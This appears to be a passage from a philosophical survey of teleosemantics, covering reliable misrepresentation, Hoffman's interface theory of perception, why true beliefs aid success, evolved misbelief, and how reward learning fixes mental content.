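The cockroach's alarm is occasionally right, but Mendelovici asks about states that never are. She compares them with an aptitude test that gives each student about the same score every time but doesn't measure aptitude. Similarly, a state might respond consistently to certain things but always misrepresent them, which she calls reliable misrepresentation. For example, if nothing is really sweet or bitter, we misrepresent sugary foods as sweet and many toxic substances as bitter, but telling them apart still helps us survive.

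Teleosemantics seems to rule out the view that experiences of sweetness are always false because nothing is sweet. If nothing has ever been sweet, sweetness cannot have helped our ancestors. Sugar did help them, so the experience represents sugar and is usually true.

Artiga replies that teleosemantics can allow for most cases of reliable misrepresentation. Mendelovici originally required only that most of a state's uses be false, and the cockroach's alarm probably meets that condition. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, accepts this correction and now requires all of the uses to be false. She concentrates on "clean cases," in which the state is useful, has robust causes and stays the same over many generations. She and Artiga agree that teleosemantics excludes clean cases, but only she thinks this is a fault.

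Artiga thinks Mendelovici's objection merely restates the theory, because a state that represents whatever explains its selection can't represent something else. Mendelovici answers by describing a theory on which a person imagines something if and only if it is true. This implies that whatever you imagine is true. A defender could say that, according to the theory, this means only that whatever is true is true, but the theory would be no more acceptable. I think she is right that a consequence can count against a theory however directly it follows.

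She is most troubled by the consequence that we could establish the existence of sweetness just by noticing that we experience it and that the experience is useful, without examining any food. Artiga defends such inferences with the example of arachnophobia. Some researchers think that evolution gave mammals a tendency to fear spiders, while critics object that only 0.1% of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous. Both sides assume that the tendency could have evolved only if there had been enough poisonous spiders. But the example supports Artiga less than he supposes, because the critics are using facts about spiders to test a claim about selection, and nobody infers from the fear alone that the spiders were poisonous.

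A better reply, which Neander's defenders can also give about colour, is that having an experience doesn't tell us which property it represents. Mendelovici answers that behaviour is also evidence of content. People can recognise a dictionary in the dark by its weight, but they may also wrongly infer that it would be hard to lift on the Moon. This mistake would make sense if they experienced heaviness as belonging to the dictionary itself, although it depends on the Earth's gravity. A teleosemanticist can say instead that the experience correctly represents how hard the dictionary is to lift here, and that only the inference is mistaken. Both explanations fit the behaviour, so the case doesn't settle the dispute.

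On Millikan's, Papineau's and Shea's theories, a state that gets its content directly from the occasions that led to its selection cannot have been false on all of them, because its content is a condition that helped to explain the successes on those occasions.

A state that gets its content from a larger system can be false every time it occurs. Mendelovici imagines that, by chance, there is never any nectar in a certain direction from any hive, but something in the environment makes bees dance for that direction anyway. The mapping rule gives these dances a content because other dances were often true, even though these are always false. A thought composed of several concepts could also be false every time, as thoughts that there is a unicorn nearby presumably are. Her objection doesn't apply to such thoughts, because it covers only representations that are supposed to get their contents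 directly from tracking.

### When the environment changes

A state that was once true can also become false every time it occurs. If hawks disappeared, pigeons would still set off the animal's alarm in 10% of moments. Every alarm would be false and would reduce the animal's fitness by 1 unit, but the alarm would keep its meaning, as a scrambled bee dance does. Selection would tend to remove the response, though Artiga notes that many years or even centuries can pass before a population evolves.

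He also imagines a toad that grows up in a laboratory where the only dark, moving things are nutritious pellets. He thinks the toad misrepresents the pellets all its life. This assumes that the toad's mental state represents flies. If it represents food, as Millikan's theory implies, the toad is right about the pellets. Mendelovici replies that such cases don't last. The pellets now keep toads alive, so after enough selection the state will come to represent pellets and will usually be true.

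A state's content doesn't change as soon as the state becomes useful in a new way. Mendelovici borrows an example from Millikan in which a chameleon matches its surroundings so badly that a passer-by takes pity on it and moves it to a surface it matches. The chameleon's colour-changing mechanism has performed its function, but not in the Normal way. Even if people rescued every living chameleon like this, the mechanism would at first exist only because it had hidden their ancestors. Human pity would become a Normal condition once it helped to explain why later chameleons still had the mechanism. Theorists who tie functions to recent selection need to decide how recent it must be, so for some generations it may be unclear which function the mechanism has. The content of the toad's state may be unclear for the same reason.

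On a teleosemantic account, if an animal's alarm means *danger*, we can infer that the alarm used to coincide with danger more often than chance would predict, and that running sometimes saved the animal's ancestors. We can't infer what proportion of those early alarms were true. To find out what proportion are true today, we would have to count how often the alarm is set off by hawks and how often by harmless birds such as pigeons.

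## Whether evolved perception represents benefits or objective properties

A hawk is dangerous to a mouse but not to a cow, so an alarm that means *danger* represents a situation as it affects a particular animal. In *The Interface Theory of Perception* (Hoffman, Singh and Prakash 2015), the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue much more broadly that natural selection tunes perception in general to fitness payoffs (what an outcome contributes to survival and reproduction) and not to the structure of the world.

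Donald Hoffman and colleagues compare perception to a computer desktop. A blue, rectangular icon helps you open or delete a file, though the file itself is neither blue nor rectangular. In their view, space and time are our desktop, and physical objects are the icons on it. To support this, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* that as the numbers of possible world states and payoffs grow, the proportion of payoff functions that preserve the order of those states approaches zero.

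### A perceiver tuned to payoffs

Suppose an animal drinks from pools whose water level varies from 1 to 5. A nearly empty pool is foul, and the animal may fall into a full one, so drinking benefits the animal most when the water level is in the middle.

| Water level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The animal has only two perceptual states for water. State M occurs when the level is 2, 3 or 4, and state E occurs when it is 1 or 5. Suppose that all levels are equally common and that the animal always chooses between two pools. At least one of them produces M with a probability of 1 − (2/5)², or 0.84. The average payoff is 14/3 from a pool that produces M and 1 from a pool that produces E, so the animal averages

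0.84 × 14/3 + 0.16 × 1 = 4.08.

Choosing blindly would give it 3.2. Another animal might have two states that keep the levels in order, so that every level that produces one state is higher than every level that produces the other. The best such arrangement has one state for level 1 and the other for levels 2 to 5, and averages only 3.64. Selection would therefore favour M and E.

Hoffman and colleagues describe a simulation by Justin Mark that had a similar result. Robots gathered cans from squares that held up to ten, and the payoffs for 0 to 10 cans were 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. Each robot saw a square as either red or green, and its genes determined which colour it saw for each number of cans. After 500 generations, the skilled robots all saw one colour for 0, 1, 9 and 10 cans and the other colour for the rest. Hoffman and colleagues claim that dividing the squares into those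 with 0 to 5 cans and those with 6 to 10 would have given no information about payoffs. This is slightly too strong, because the average payoffs would be about 4.8 and 3.8 if all numbers were equally common. But the evolved division is far more useful, with averages of 0.5 and 6.6.

### What the animal's state represents

On an informational theory, M means *between 2 and 4*, because those levels produce it. On a use-based theory, M means *a beneficial amount*, because drinking after M helped the animal's ancestors when the amount was beneficial. "Beneficial" has to mean something like "better than a blind choice", since even levels 1 and 5 have some payoff.

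On either theory, M can be true or false. If glare on the water makes a pool at level 5 produce M, both contents are false. One content can also be true while the other is false, as with the frog's rival contents. Suppose the banks wear down, so that full pools become the safest and level 2 becomes a poor choice. If a pool at level 2 then produces M, M is true if it means *between 2 and 4* but false if it means *a beneficial amount*.

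Neither interpretation preserves the order of the levels. E covers both the lowest and highest levels, so if a pool changes from producing M to producing E, the animal can't tell whether the water has risen or fallen.

Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, suspects that Millikan's theory has to describe the frog's state as representing something "good for frogs", which is even closer to a benefit than *frog food*. But a use-based theorist may be able to avoid such contents. The fact that the pool was neither foul nor dangerously full explains why drinking was beneficial better than the fact that the amount was beneficial, which explains very little. If content is whatever explains success, *between 2 and 4* may be the better answer even on a use-based theory.

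### Reality, relativity and structure

Hoffman and colleagues count perception as veridical, or truthful, only if it preserves structure such as order. This criterion combines three separate questions: whether the represented property is real, whether it is relative to the organism, and whether the perceiver's states preserve the structure of what they represent.

| What the animal's states represent | Is the property real? | Is it relative to the animal? | Do the states preserve the order of levels? |
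|---|---|---|---|
| The exact level, with one state for each | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whether the level is between 2 and 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Whether the amount is beneficial | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many days the pool would last this animal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

States can also preserve an order while representing something that does not exist. An eighteenth-century chemist might have ranked fuels by how much phlogiston they contained, and the ranking might have matched how well they burned, even though there is no phlogiston.

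Cohen (2015), in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, objects that we can't judge whether a state is true until we know what it represents. He adds that if the winning states in these simulations carry information about payoffs, then they represent payoffs, and represent them truly. The simulations would then show only that representing payoffs is more useful than representing quantities.

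Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015), in *Probing the interface theory of perception*, reply that we can use logic and information theory to establish truth and falsity without considering content. One of their examples is the formula "p and (not-p or q)", which they say we can recognise as false without knowing what p and q are. But the formula is true whenever p and q are both true, so we do need to know more about them. Prakash and colleagues offer a better example, an error-correcting code, which can detect that a message changed during transmission without anyone knowing what the message means. But this doesn't show that we can check whether the message is true without knowing what it means, because a false message can also be transmitted without errors.

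Hoffman and colleagues also reply that payoffs are not properties of the world, since they would disappear if the organism did. But this shows only that payoffs are relative to an organism. Prakash and colleagues themselves point out that eucalyptus leaves feed a hungry koala but poison a hungry person. Someone who believes the leaves are poisonous to people has a true belief, even though it is about a relation between leaves and people.

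A more serious reply is that selection only favours whatever does a little better than the competition, so perception needn't represent payoffs accurately either. This is a good reason not to assume that perceptual states are always true or very precise. But a state can be imprecise and still be true. M is true of both level 2 and level 3, even though it doesn't distinguish them and level 3 is better.

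Finally, Hoffman and colleagues point out that when a bottle looks brown and glossy, the experience doesn't present a payoff as brown and glossy. They think the contents of experiences concern what to do to survive, not what exists. Cohen's discussion of the computer desktop suggests an answer, since a blue icon doesn't represent its file as blue. The icon can also guide action and describe something at the same time, as Millikan thinks the simplest representations do, because clicking on it will open a file only if there is one to open.

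### Sensing temperature

The philosopher Kathleen Akins had already used evidence from neurobiology to challenge the view that the senses represent objective features of the world. In *Of sensory systems and the "aboutness" of mental states* (1996), she argues that the senses can be "narcissistic", meaning that they serve the animal's needs and do not have to represent any single external property.

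Her best-known example is temperature. The skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold, and their density varies across the body, so the same temperature can produce different responses in different places. A warmth receptor responds most strongly at one temperature and more weakly on either side, so two different temperatures can produce the same response. Receptors also respond to changes in temperature, so if you move one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same tepid water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

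If the job of these receptors is to measure the temperature of things outside the body, they do it badly. But an animal also needs to protect its skin and keep its body at the right temperature, and some parts of the body may need more protection than others.

One reply is that the receptors may still represent something objective, because the flow of heat into or out of the skin is as real as temperature. In the tepid water, one hand is losing heat and the other is gaining it, so both signals are accurate if they represent this flow. Similarly, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature because it draws heat from the hand faster.

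This reply doesn't explain why the same heat loss produces a stronger response in one part of the body than in another. A teleosemanticist could say that the signals mean something like *too cold for this part of the body*. This content is relative to the animal, but it can still be false, for example when menthol triggers the cold receptors in warm skin.

Akins's argument shows that we shouldn't expect every receptor to represent a property with a familiar name, such as *cold*. It leaves open how people and other animals come to represent the temperature of objects. The brain may do this partly by combining signals from different receptors. If one receptor responds equally to two temperatures, the brain can tell them apart using a second receptor that responds only to the higher one.

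### One state with many uses

Combining signals also matters in Martínez's reply to Hoffman. Martínez accepts for the sake of argument that truthful perception preserves order, but denies that selection generally works against such perception. In his reconstruction of Hoffman's model, a perceiver detects a quantity between 0 and 1 in each of three resources, assigns each resource one of four signals with a fixed ranking, and takes the resource with the highest signal. If the payoff rises steadily with the quantity, the best signals preserve order. If the payoff peaks at 0.5 and falls on both sides, the best order-preserving signals average a payoff of 0.48, while signals tuned to payoffs can average 0.67.

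Martínez then changes one assumption. Some bark beetles choose a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. In his model, the payoff peaks at an odour strength of 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light trees. The beetle can't smell the colour of the bark, so it has to see it.

| Signals from the sense of smell | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Tuned to payoffs on one kind of tree | 0.40 |
| Tuned to payoffs on both kinds at once | 0.44 |
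| Order-preserving | 0.66 |

Order-preserving signals do best because the beetle can choose the weakest odour when the bark is dark and the strongest when the bark is light. They keep this advantage if the two peaks are more than about 0.15 apart. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because only the beetle with order-preserving signals takes account of the bark when it chooses.

We can make a fairer comparison with the pools. Suppose the animal also jumps into pools to escape from predators, and the payoff for escaping is equal to the water level. M and E are then useless for escaping, because the average payoff is 3 whichever of them occurs. Give the animal a third state and suppose that it needs to drink and to escape equally often. It always chooses between two pools, and it always makes the best use of its states for its current need. There are 25 ways to divide the five levels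 among three states. The best two are

- 1, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5
- 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5.

Both preserve order and have an average payoff of 3.88, compared with 3.74 for the best division that doesn't. But if the animal has only two states, the best divisions don't preserve order, even with both uses (3.56 against 3.54). Having several uses therefore favours order only if the animal has enough states.

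In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from evolutionary simulations. They point out that perception often stays the same when our goals change; a stick, for example, looks much the same whether you want to burn it or defend yourself with it. In their simulations, the difference between payoff-tuned and veridical perception disappeared as the number of independent payoff functions increased. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci et al. argue that partly accurate perception also does better when the environment changes.

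Hoffman and his colleagues had considered such possibilities before Martínez's paper. According to Berke and colleagues, Hoffman and Singh wrote in 2012 that there was no principled reason to expect several payoff functions to produce veridical perception, but that the question would stay open until someone modelled it. In 2015, Hoffman and colleagues answered Barton Anderson, who had argued that an animal needs to know whether it has too much salt or too little, since the two problems require opposite actions. They replied that the animal can try an action and find out whether its payoff improves. They added that a food's value depends on so many vitamins, minerals and other substances that no animal could track them all, though it can learn that eggs are better to eat than poison ivy.

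Trial and error can work if a wrong first step does little harm, but not if the animal has only one chance to escape. The argument about food is stronger. An animal that uses a taste only to decide whether to eat may well do best with a state that tracks the food's overall benefit, and there may be no simpler property for that state to represent.

A state with many uses is harder to interpret as representing a benefit. Suppose the animal at the pools has a state for levels 2 and 3. These levels are good for drinking but poor for escaping, so the state can't simply mean *a beneficial amount*. Hoffman could say that it represents a list of payoffs, one for each action. But the list would grow with every new use, and the water level would explain every item on it. The content *level 2 or 3* is simpler and explains the animal's success in both drinking and escaping. The beetle's smell signals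 also can't mean *good tree*, because the same odour is a good sign on one kind of tree and a bad sign on the other.

### From payoffs to truth

Hoffman's models do undermine the common argument that our perceptions must mirror the structure of the world because accurate perception is useful. M and E are the most useful pair of states for an animal that only drinks from the pools, yet they leave out the order of the water levels. The usefulness of human perception doesn't by itself rule out similar gaps.

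To show that perceptions are false, Hoffman would need to show that their contents don't match the world. The fact that perception is tuned to payoffs doesn't show this by itself. As Cohen points out, animals usually detect payoffs by detecting other features, so selection for detecting one tends to be selection for detecting the other. Even a state that represented only a benefit would be true whenever the benefit was present.

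Hoffman's further claim, that space, time and physical objects are only part of an interface, raises another problem. His argument begins with resources and the creatures that compete for them, and if these don't exist, it is unclear what the payoffs depended on. Prakash and colleagues reply that natural selection requires only variation, selection and retention, and does not depend on assumptions about organisms or DNA. The mathematics may therefore still hold, but a teleosemanticist also needs to know what the animal's ancestors were responding to when they did well. If they were responding to something other than pools of water, M would represent that instead, perhaps quite accurately.

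## Why true beliefs tend to help their holders

People with true beliefs tend to get what they want more often than people with false ones. Teleosemantics has a simple explanation, which is that a belief's truth condition is the condition under which acting on the belief succeeds, so someone who acts on a true belief can expect to succeed. Critics think this is too simple, because a theory that defines truth by success may be unable to use truth to explain success.

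### From Ramsey to selection

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested the connection in a 1927 paper, "Facts and Propositions". He considered a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey was willing to say that the chicken believes they are poisonous. He proposed that any set of actions that is useful exactly when *p* is true might count as a belief that *p*. He did not extend the idea to beliefs expressed in words.

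J. T. Whyte extended this idea to all beliefs in 1990. On his theory, called success semantics, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, when the belief combines with any desire to cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire. Papineau's account of belief is closely related.

The claim that true beliefs guarantee successful action faces an objection. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, describes someone who correctly believes that the cookies are in the cupboard and that the cupboard is in the kitchen, but doesn't know that the cupboard is locked. The action fails even though all the beliefs behind it are true. Whyte answered that anyone who acts also believes that nothing physical stands in the way, and that this "no-impediment belief" was false.

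Nanay replies that the answer fails on either definition of such beliefs. If they are the beliefs we need to be motivated to act, their truth doesn't guarantee success. We can act without believing that there are no obstacles, as long as we don't believe that there are any, and we often try things we think only might work. If they are whatever beliefs would complete the guarantee if true, then true beliefs guarantee success by definition, and the theory is empty. Nanay keeps Ramsey's idea only for the states that guide action most directly, which he thinks are simpler than beliefs. Dokic and Engel, in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, defend the guarantee by arguing that an agent need not explicitly represent every possible obstacle. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that neither revision solves the theory's problems.

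Appealing to selection gives teleosemantics two advantages over Whyte's definition. The definition mentions the fulfilment of desires, so it presupposes that desires have contents, which a history of selection can supply. Teleosemantics also need not require that true beliefs guarantee success. On Millikan's theory, a belief is about cookies in the cupboard if their being there helps to explain why acting on such beliefs worked when it did. A locked door can then make a true belief useless without making it false, though the theory still has to explain why the belief's content does not include the door being unlocked, since that also helps to explain the past successes.

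### The charge of circularity

Godfrey-Smith suggested in 1996 that theories like Millikan's explain success in much the way that a candidate doctor in a Molière comedy explains why opium puts people to sleep. The candidate says that opium has a "dormitive virtue", which is only another name for the power to put people to sleep. If the truth of a belief is to explain success, Godfrey-Smith wrote, it "must be conceptually distinct from the fact of success".

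Shea developed the objection in *Consumers need information* (2007). Artiga's *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity* reconstructs it roughly as follows. Teleosemantics explains true belief by successful behaviour. If success explains true belief, then true belief can't explain success. But true belief does help to explain success, so teleosemantics is wrong. Someone like Egan, who regards content as a gloss, could deny that truth explains anything here. That reply would be odd coming from a teleosemanticist, since teleosemanticists argue that content is real.

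The obvious reply is that the theory defines content by past successes and uses that content to explain a present one. Godfrey-Smith had noticed this, but Shea thinks it makes little difference. In Shea's view, calling a belief true means that the present case fits the same pattern as the earlier ones. This rules out luck and help from other people, but it doesn't explain why truth led to success.

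Shea's remedy is to add an input condition. A state R carries information about a condition C if, for some common natural reason within a particular region and period,

chance(C | R occurs) > chance(C | R does not occur).

For R to represent C, Shea requires that R carry information about C and that its having carried this information in the past help explain why the system exists. C must also be the condition that explains why the behaviour succeeds. He draws a comparison with pain. If "pain" meant only *whatever makes people avoid things*, pain couldn't explain why they avoid things. But if injury also causes pain, and pain also causes anxiety, we can identify pain in other ways, and citing it becomes informative. Similarly, we can establish that a state correlates with food without mentioning whether anyone succeeded in eating, so citing that correlation can also be informative.

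Artiga doubts that the extra condition helps. In Shea's sense, a false belief carries the same information as a true one of the same type, because the correlation belongs to the type. Information may therefore explain why someone acted sensibly, but not why one action succeeded and another failed. The condition also seems to exclude some new signals. If a bee performs a dance that no bee has performed before, and there is no nectar where it points, that dance has never correlated with nectar there. Shea could apply the condition to the whole system of dances, but his definition applies it to each dance. Millikan also rejects the condition, and holds that truth can explain success without any mention of natural information.

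Artiga defends the reply that Shea dismissed. To call a glass fragile is to say how it would behave now, but to give a belief's content is to say something about the past. He draws on the biological distinction between calling tusks adaptive, which means that they help elephants in present conditions, and calling them an adaptation, which means that they helped in the past. Tusks are still an adaptation even though hunters now kill thousands of elephants a year for their ivory. Similarly, a condition that made past actions succeed may hold today without making today's action succeed. Truth is therefore a different fact from present success and can help to explain it.

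This answers the charge that the explanation is empty, but not the worry that it appeals to history. In *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, Wrenn argues that an action's success depends on what a belief can cause now, not on the belief's history. His target is theories that make a belief's content depend on how the belief came about. He sets teleosemantics aside because he thinks it explains truth by success, but his point seems to apply to it as well, since what happened to a person's ancestors is not what moves that person's body now.

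A teleosemanticist can agree that the belief's physical properties move the legs and that the food in the fridge makes the trip worthwhile. We use the history to identify which of the conditions in the kitchen to compare with the belief. To explain a single trip, we could leave truth out and say only that there was food in the fridge.

### Going to the fridge

Suppose that Anna believes there is food in her fridge. What she does about it depends on what she wants.

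| What Anna wants | What she does | If there is food in the fridge | If the fridge is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| To eat | Goes to the fridge | She eats | She finds nothing |
| To feed a guest | Tells the guest to look in the fridge | The guest eats | The guest finds nothing |
| To have supper without going out again | Walks past the shop on her way home | She has supper at home | She has to go out again |

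The three actions involve almost entirely different movements, and one of them doesn't take her near the kitchen. But they all succeed under the same condition, the truth condition of her belief. If we knew only that she habitually walked to the fridge, we could explain the first row but would have no reason to expect the other two.

The last column is just as important. When the fridge is empty, Anna's belief and movements are the same, but all three actions fail in ways we can predict from the belief's content. A "dormitive virtue" supports no such predictions. There are exceptions, such as when a neighbour turns up with a pizza, but then Anna gets her supper by luck.

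Wrenn distinguishes singular success, in which one action succeeds, from systematic success, in which many actions that draw on the same beliefs tend to succeed. He warns that explaining each success separately may not explain the pattern. Explaining why each animal in a population has the sex it has, for example, wouldn't explain the ratio of males to females. Anna's belief explains the pattern because the same condition appears in every row. Wrenn also points out that true beliefs may usually lead to true conclusions about how to act, but false beliefs may do so at least as often. To attribute Anna's success to the truth of her belief, we need to know how she would have done with a false one, which the last column shows.

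### When truth doesn't pay

The table measures success by what Anna wants, which need not be good for her or her genes. Someone who wants no children and correctly believes that a certain pill prevents pregnancy will lower her biological fitness by acting on that true belief. Success also need not be morally good. Shea points out that correct representations can help someone catch a falling child or stab a person in the heart.

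Finding out the truth also takes time. Suppose that Anna's fridge has food in it on nine evenings out of ten, and that going out again when it is empty takes her ten minutes longer than stopping at the shop on her way home. If she always assumes that there is food, she loses an average of one minute an evening. If she made a three-minute phone call to check, she would never be wrong but would lose three minutes every evening. Checking would save time only if the fridge were empty on more than three evenings in ten.

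Some true beliefs are useless or take too many resources to form. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett ask whether a false belief can be better for its holder's fitness than a true one. They look for false beliefs that evolution favoured for their own effects, not just as by-products of something useful, and reject most of the candidates.

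| Candidate | Proposed benefit | McKay and Dennett's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating a danger | Avoids the more costly kind of mistake | Cautious action may be enough, without a false belief |
| Delusions | Protect a person from despair | Comfort is not the same as fitness |
| Belief in gods who punish | Discourages selfish acts that others might detect | No strong evidence that belief produces the effect |
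| Self-deception | Makes it easier to deceive others | No direct evidence |
| Belief in a sham treatment | Helps the patient recover | By-product of a useful response to real help |
| Unrealistically positive beliefs | Encourage care for one's family, and improve health | The best candidate |

Overestimating danger seems to be the strongest of the rejected candidates, since frequent false alarms can do less harm than one missed danger. McKay and Dennett answer that when we look before crossing a quiet road, we believe only that a car might be coming. That belief is true even if the road is empty.

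In one experiment on religion, people who had unscrambled sentences containing words such as "God" and "prophet" gave more money to a stranger. But words such as "civic" and "contract" had a similar effect, so the generosity need not have come from a sense that a god was watching. McKay and his colleagues found some evidence against the proposed benefit of self-deception. People who scored high on a measure of self-deception were less likely to be chosen as partners when the stakes of a game doubled.

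Sham treatments help some patients. McKay and Dennett follow the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who suggests that the body holds back its immune response, which uses a lot of energy, until there are signs that help has arrived. Those signs were mostly genuine in the past, so the body evolved to respond to them, and a sugar pill can trigger the same response.

That leaves positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's family or one's future. In one study, 95% of people rated their partners more favourably than the average partner on qualities such as intelligence and warmth. In another, 86% of parents credited their own child with more good qualities than the average child has. Such beliefs might make people better partners and parents. A study of men with AIDS in the late 1980s found that those who realistically accepted their coming death typically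 died nine months earlier than those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis, symptoms and the men's own reports of their health. But the men who accepted death may have noticed signs of decline that none of these measures captured.

Other researchers dispute the verdict from both sides. Millikan (2010) questions whether even positive illusions qualify. Wilson and Lynn (2010) think that adaptive systems of belief rely heavily on false beliefs, but consider positive illusions a weak example. In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) look for a middle position.

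Teleosemantics can allow for useful false beliefs. If a patient's confidence that he will recover helps by reducing stress, it helps whether or not he recovers, so this benefit can't be what makes the belief represent recovery. For the same reason, exercise can't be what makes the alarm in Burge's rabbit represent predators. The patient's belief must get its content some other way, perhaps from concepts he also uses in beliefs whose truth does matter to what he does. McKay and Dennett likewise deny that falsity is what makes such beliefs useful. Parents who think their child is exceptional would benefit just as much if they were right.

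### How far the explanation reaches

Teleosemantics directly supports the claim that truth helped in the past, but not the claims that are easily inferred from it, that truth helps now and that evolution has made our beliefs reliable. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, a state's content is fixed by past occasions on which acting on the state succeeded partly because the condition it represents was present. For a new belief, those occasions belong to the history of its concepts or of the system that produced it.

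Whether true beliefs help on average today depends on how closely the present resembles the conditions in which our capacity for belief evolved. A true belief about where to find sugar helped people who rarely had enough to eat, but it may harm the health of someone who has too much. The theory gives us some reason to expect true beliefs to be useful where the old conditions still hold, but we would need studies of how people fare to know how often true beliefs are useful. McKay and Dennett judge that the "exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances". That is plausible, but examining a handful of false beliefs that might be useful can't tell us how common such beliefs are.

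Even if true beliefs are much more useful than false ones, it doesn't follow that the mechanisms that produce beliefs are reliable. For example, a small animal's hawk alarm can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false.

Another reason to expect human beliefs to be more reliable than that alarm is that the same belief serves many desires. Suppose someone wrongly believes that certain berries are poisonous. The mistake does little harm when she is looking for food, since she eats something else. But if rats get into her grain and she puts out the berries to kill them, the rats will eat the berries as well as the grain. A habit of leaving unfamiliar berries alone would have protected her equally well from poisoning, without leading her to use them as rat poison.

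## Learning, reinforcement and states without a history

Some beliefs have to be learned, such as the belief that a certain berry kills rats. Natural selection can explain how owls represent voles, because owls that found voles left more descendants, but none of our ancestors gained anything by representing microwave ovens, traffic lights or television celebrities. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, call this the problem of novel contents. A new bee dance gets its content from a rule that worked for older dances, but we have not evolved a rule that would make any of our mental states represent traffic lights.

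Teleosemanticists look for functions that arise within an individual's lifetime. Dretske and Garson appeal to rewards that change an animal's brain, while Millikan appeals to evolved learning mechanisms. Shea appeals to any feedback that maintains a useful outcome.

### How reward recruits a state

Garson and Papineau imagine a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron tends to fire at red things and another at blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat feed. The rat gets food only when it eats red things, so its brain keeps the connection from the first neuron and eliminates the one from the second.

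In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske describes such learning as recruitment. The first neuron's firing already indicated red, edible things. Reward gave the firing control over feeding because it indicated them, and from then on the firing had the function of indicating them.

Dretske wanted to show how content could make a difference to what an animal does. A soprano's high notes may shatter a glass, but the meaning of her words makes no difference to whether it breaks. Content seems equally irrelevant to what neurons do, since their electrical and chemical properties are enough to move the muscles. Dretske answers by distinguishing two causes. When a rat sees a red berry and eats it, the sight of the berry makes a neuron fire, which leads to feeding. The sight is the triggering cause, which explains why the rat's jaws move now. The structuring cause explains why the neuron's firing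 leads to feeding at all, and this explanation depends on what the firing indicated on earlier occasions. For Dretske, the rat's behaviour is the whole process in which the internal state produces the movement, so the structuring cause explains the behaviour even though it doesn't set off the movement.

This is why he thought only learning yields content that explains behaviour. Selection explains why a population is made up of animals with a certain reflex, but each animal has the reflex because of its genes, whereas learning rewires the individual animal whose behaviour we want to explain.

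The order of events is a problem for this account. On Dretske's own theory, the neuron's firing indicated edible things before the learning but represented them only afterwards. The earlier indication explains the new wiring, and the content can't, because it did not yet exist. Dretske can reply that the content consists partly in that history, so citing the content is a way of citing the facts that explain the wiring. But when we say that Anna went to the fridge because she believed there was food in it, we usually mean that what she believed made a difference that evening, which is a stronger claim than Dretske's reply supports.

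### What a history of reward leaves open

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how strongly an animal associates a cue with a reward. In a simple form, the strength V of each cue that is present changes on every trial by

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV),

where λ is the size of the reward, ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, and α is the rate of learning. The animal learns only from the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected. The urn learners in Skyrms's signalling games add a ball after every success, but this animal stops learning once it fully expects the reward.

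Suppose a light and a tone always occur together and a reward of 1 always follows. Both strengths start at 0, and α is 0.25. On the first trial, each cue gains 0.25 × (1 − 0), or 0.25. Their combined strength is then 0.5, so on the second trial each gains 0.25 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.125. The gains keep halving, and both strengths approach 0.5. The experimenter then separates the cues and rewards only the light.

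| Stage | Strength of the light | Strength of the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 trial together | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After 2 trials together | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| After many trials together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After 1 further trial with each cue alone | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| After 2 further trials with each cue alone | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| After many further trials with each cue alone | 1 | 0 |

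Suppose these strengths add up in an internal state that sends a rat to its feeder, and that the state represents whichever cue the rewards favoured. At the end of the joint trials, its content is undetermined. The light and the tone always occurred together and led to the same rewards, so *light*, *tone* and *light with tone* all fit the history. The choice matters if the experimenter then plays the tone alone and the rat goes to the feeder, because the state is true if it means *tone* and false if it means either of the others. After enough separate trials, only *light* still fits.

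The equal strengths of 0.5 do not show that the state is half about the light and half about the tone. If the rat learned about lights twice as fast as about tones, the strengths would settle at 2/3 and 1/3 after the same rewards. Any two strengths that add up to 1 predict the reward equally well while the cues stay together.

If only the past determines the state's content, that content became narrower during the separate trials. Buckner's forward-looking theory might imply that the state was about the light all along, because the rat's corrections were leading toward that content. But the experimenter could have decided to reward the tone instead, and it would be odd if her decision determined what the rat had represented the day before.

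The separate trials also don't settle whether the state represents *light* or *food*. On a use-based theory, the state means something like *food in the feeder* at every stage, and the rat has only learned which cue to trust. Presenting two cues separately allows reward to distinguish between them, but we still need a theory of content to choose between a cue and the benefit it leads to, as we did for the frog.

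Brains may contain something like the rule's measure of surprise. Garson and Papineau describe a widely accepted hypothesis that certain midbrain neurons release dopamine when a reward is unexpected. The dopamine may then strengthen only the connections that were active at the time.

### Whether selection requires copying

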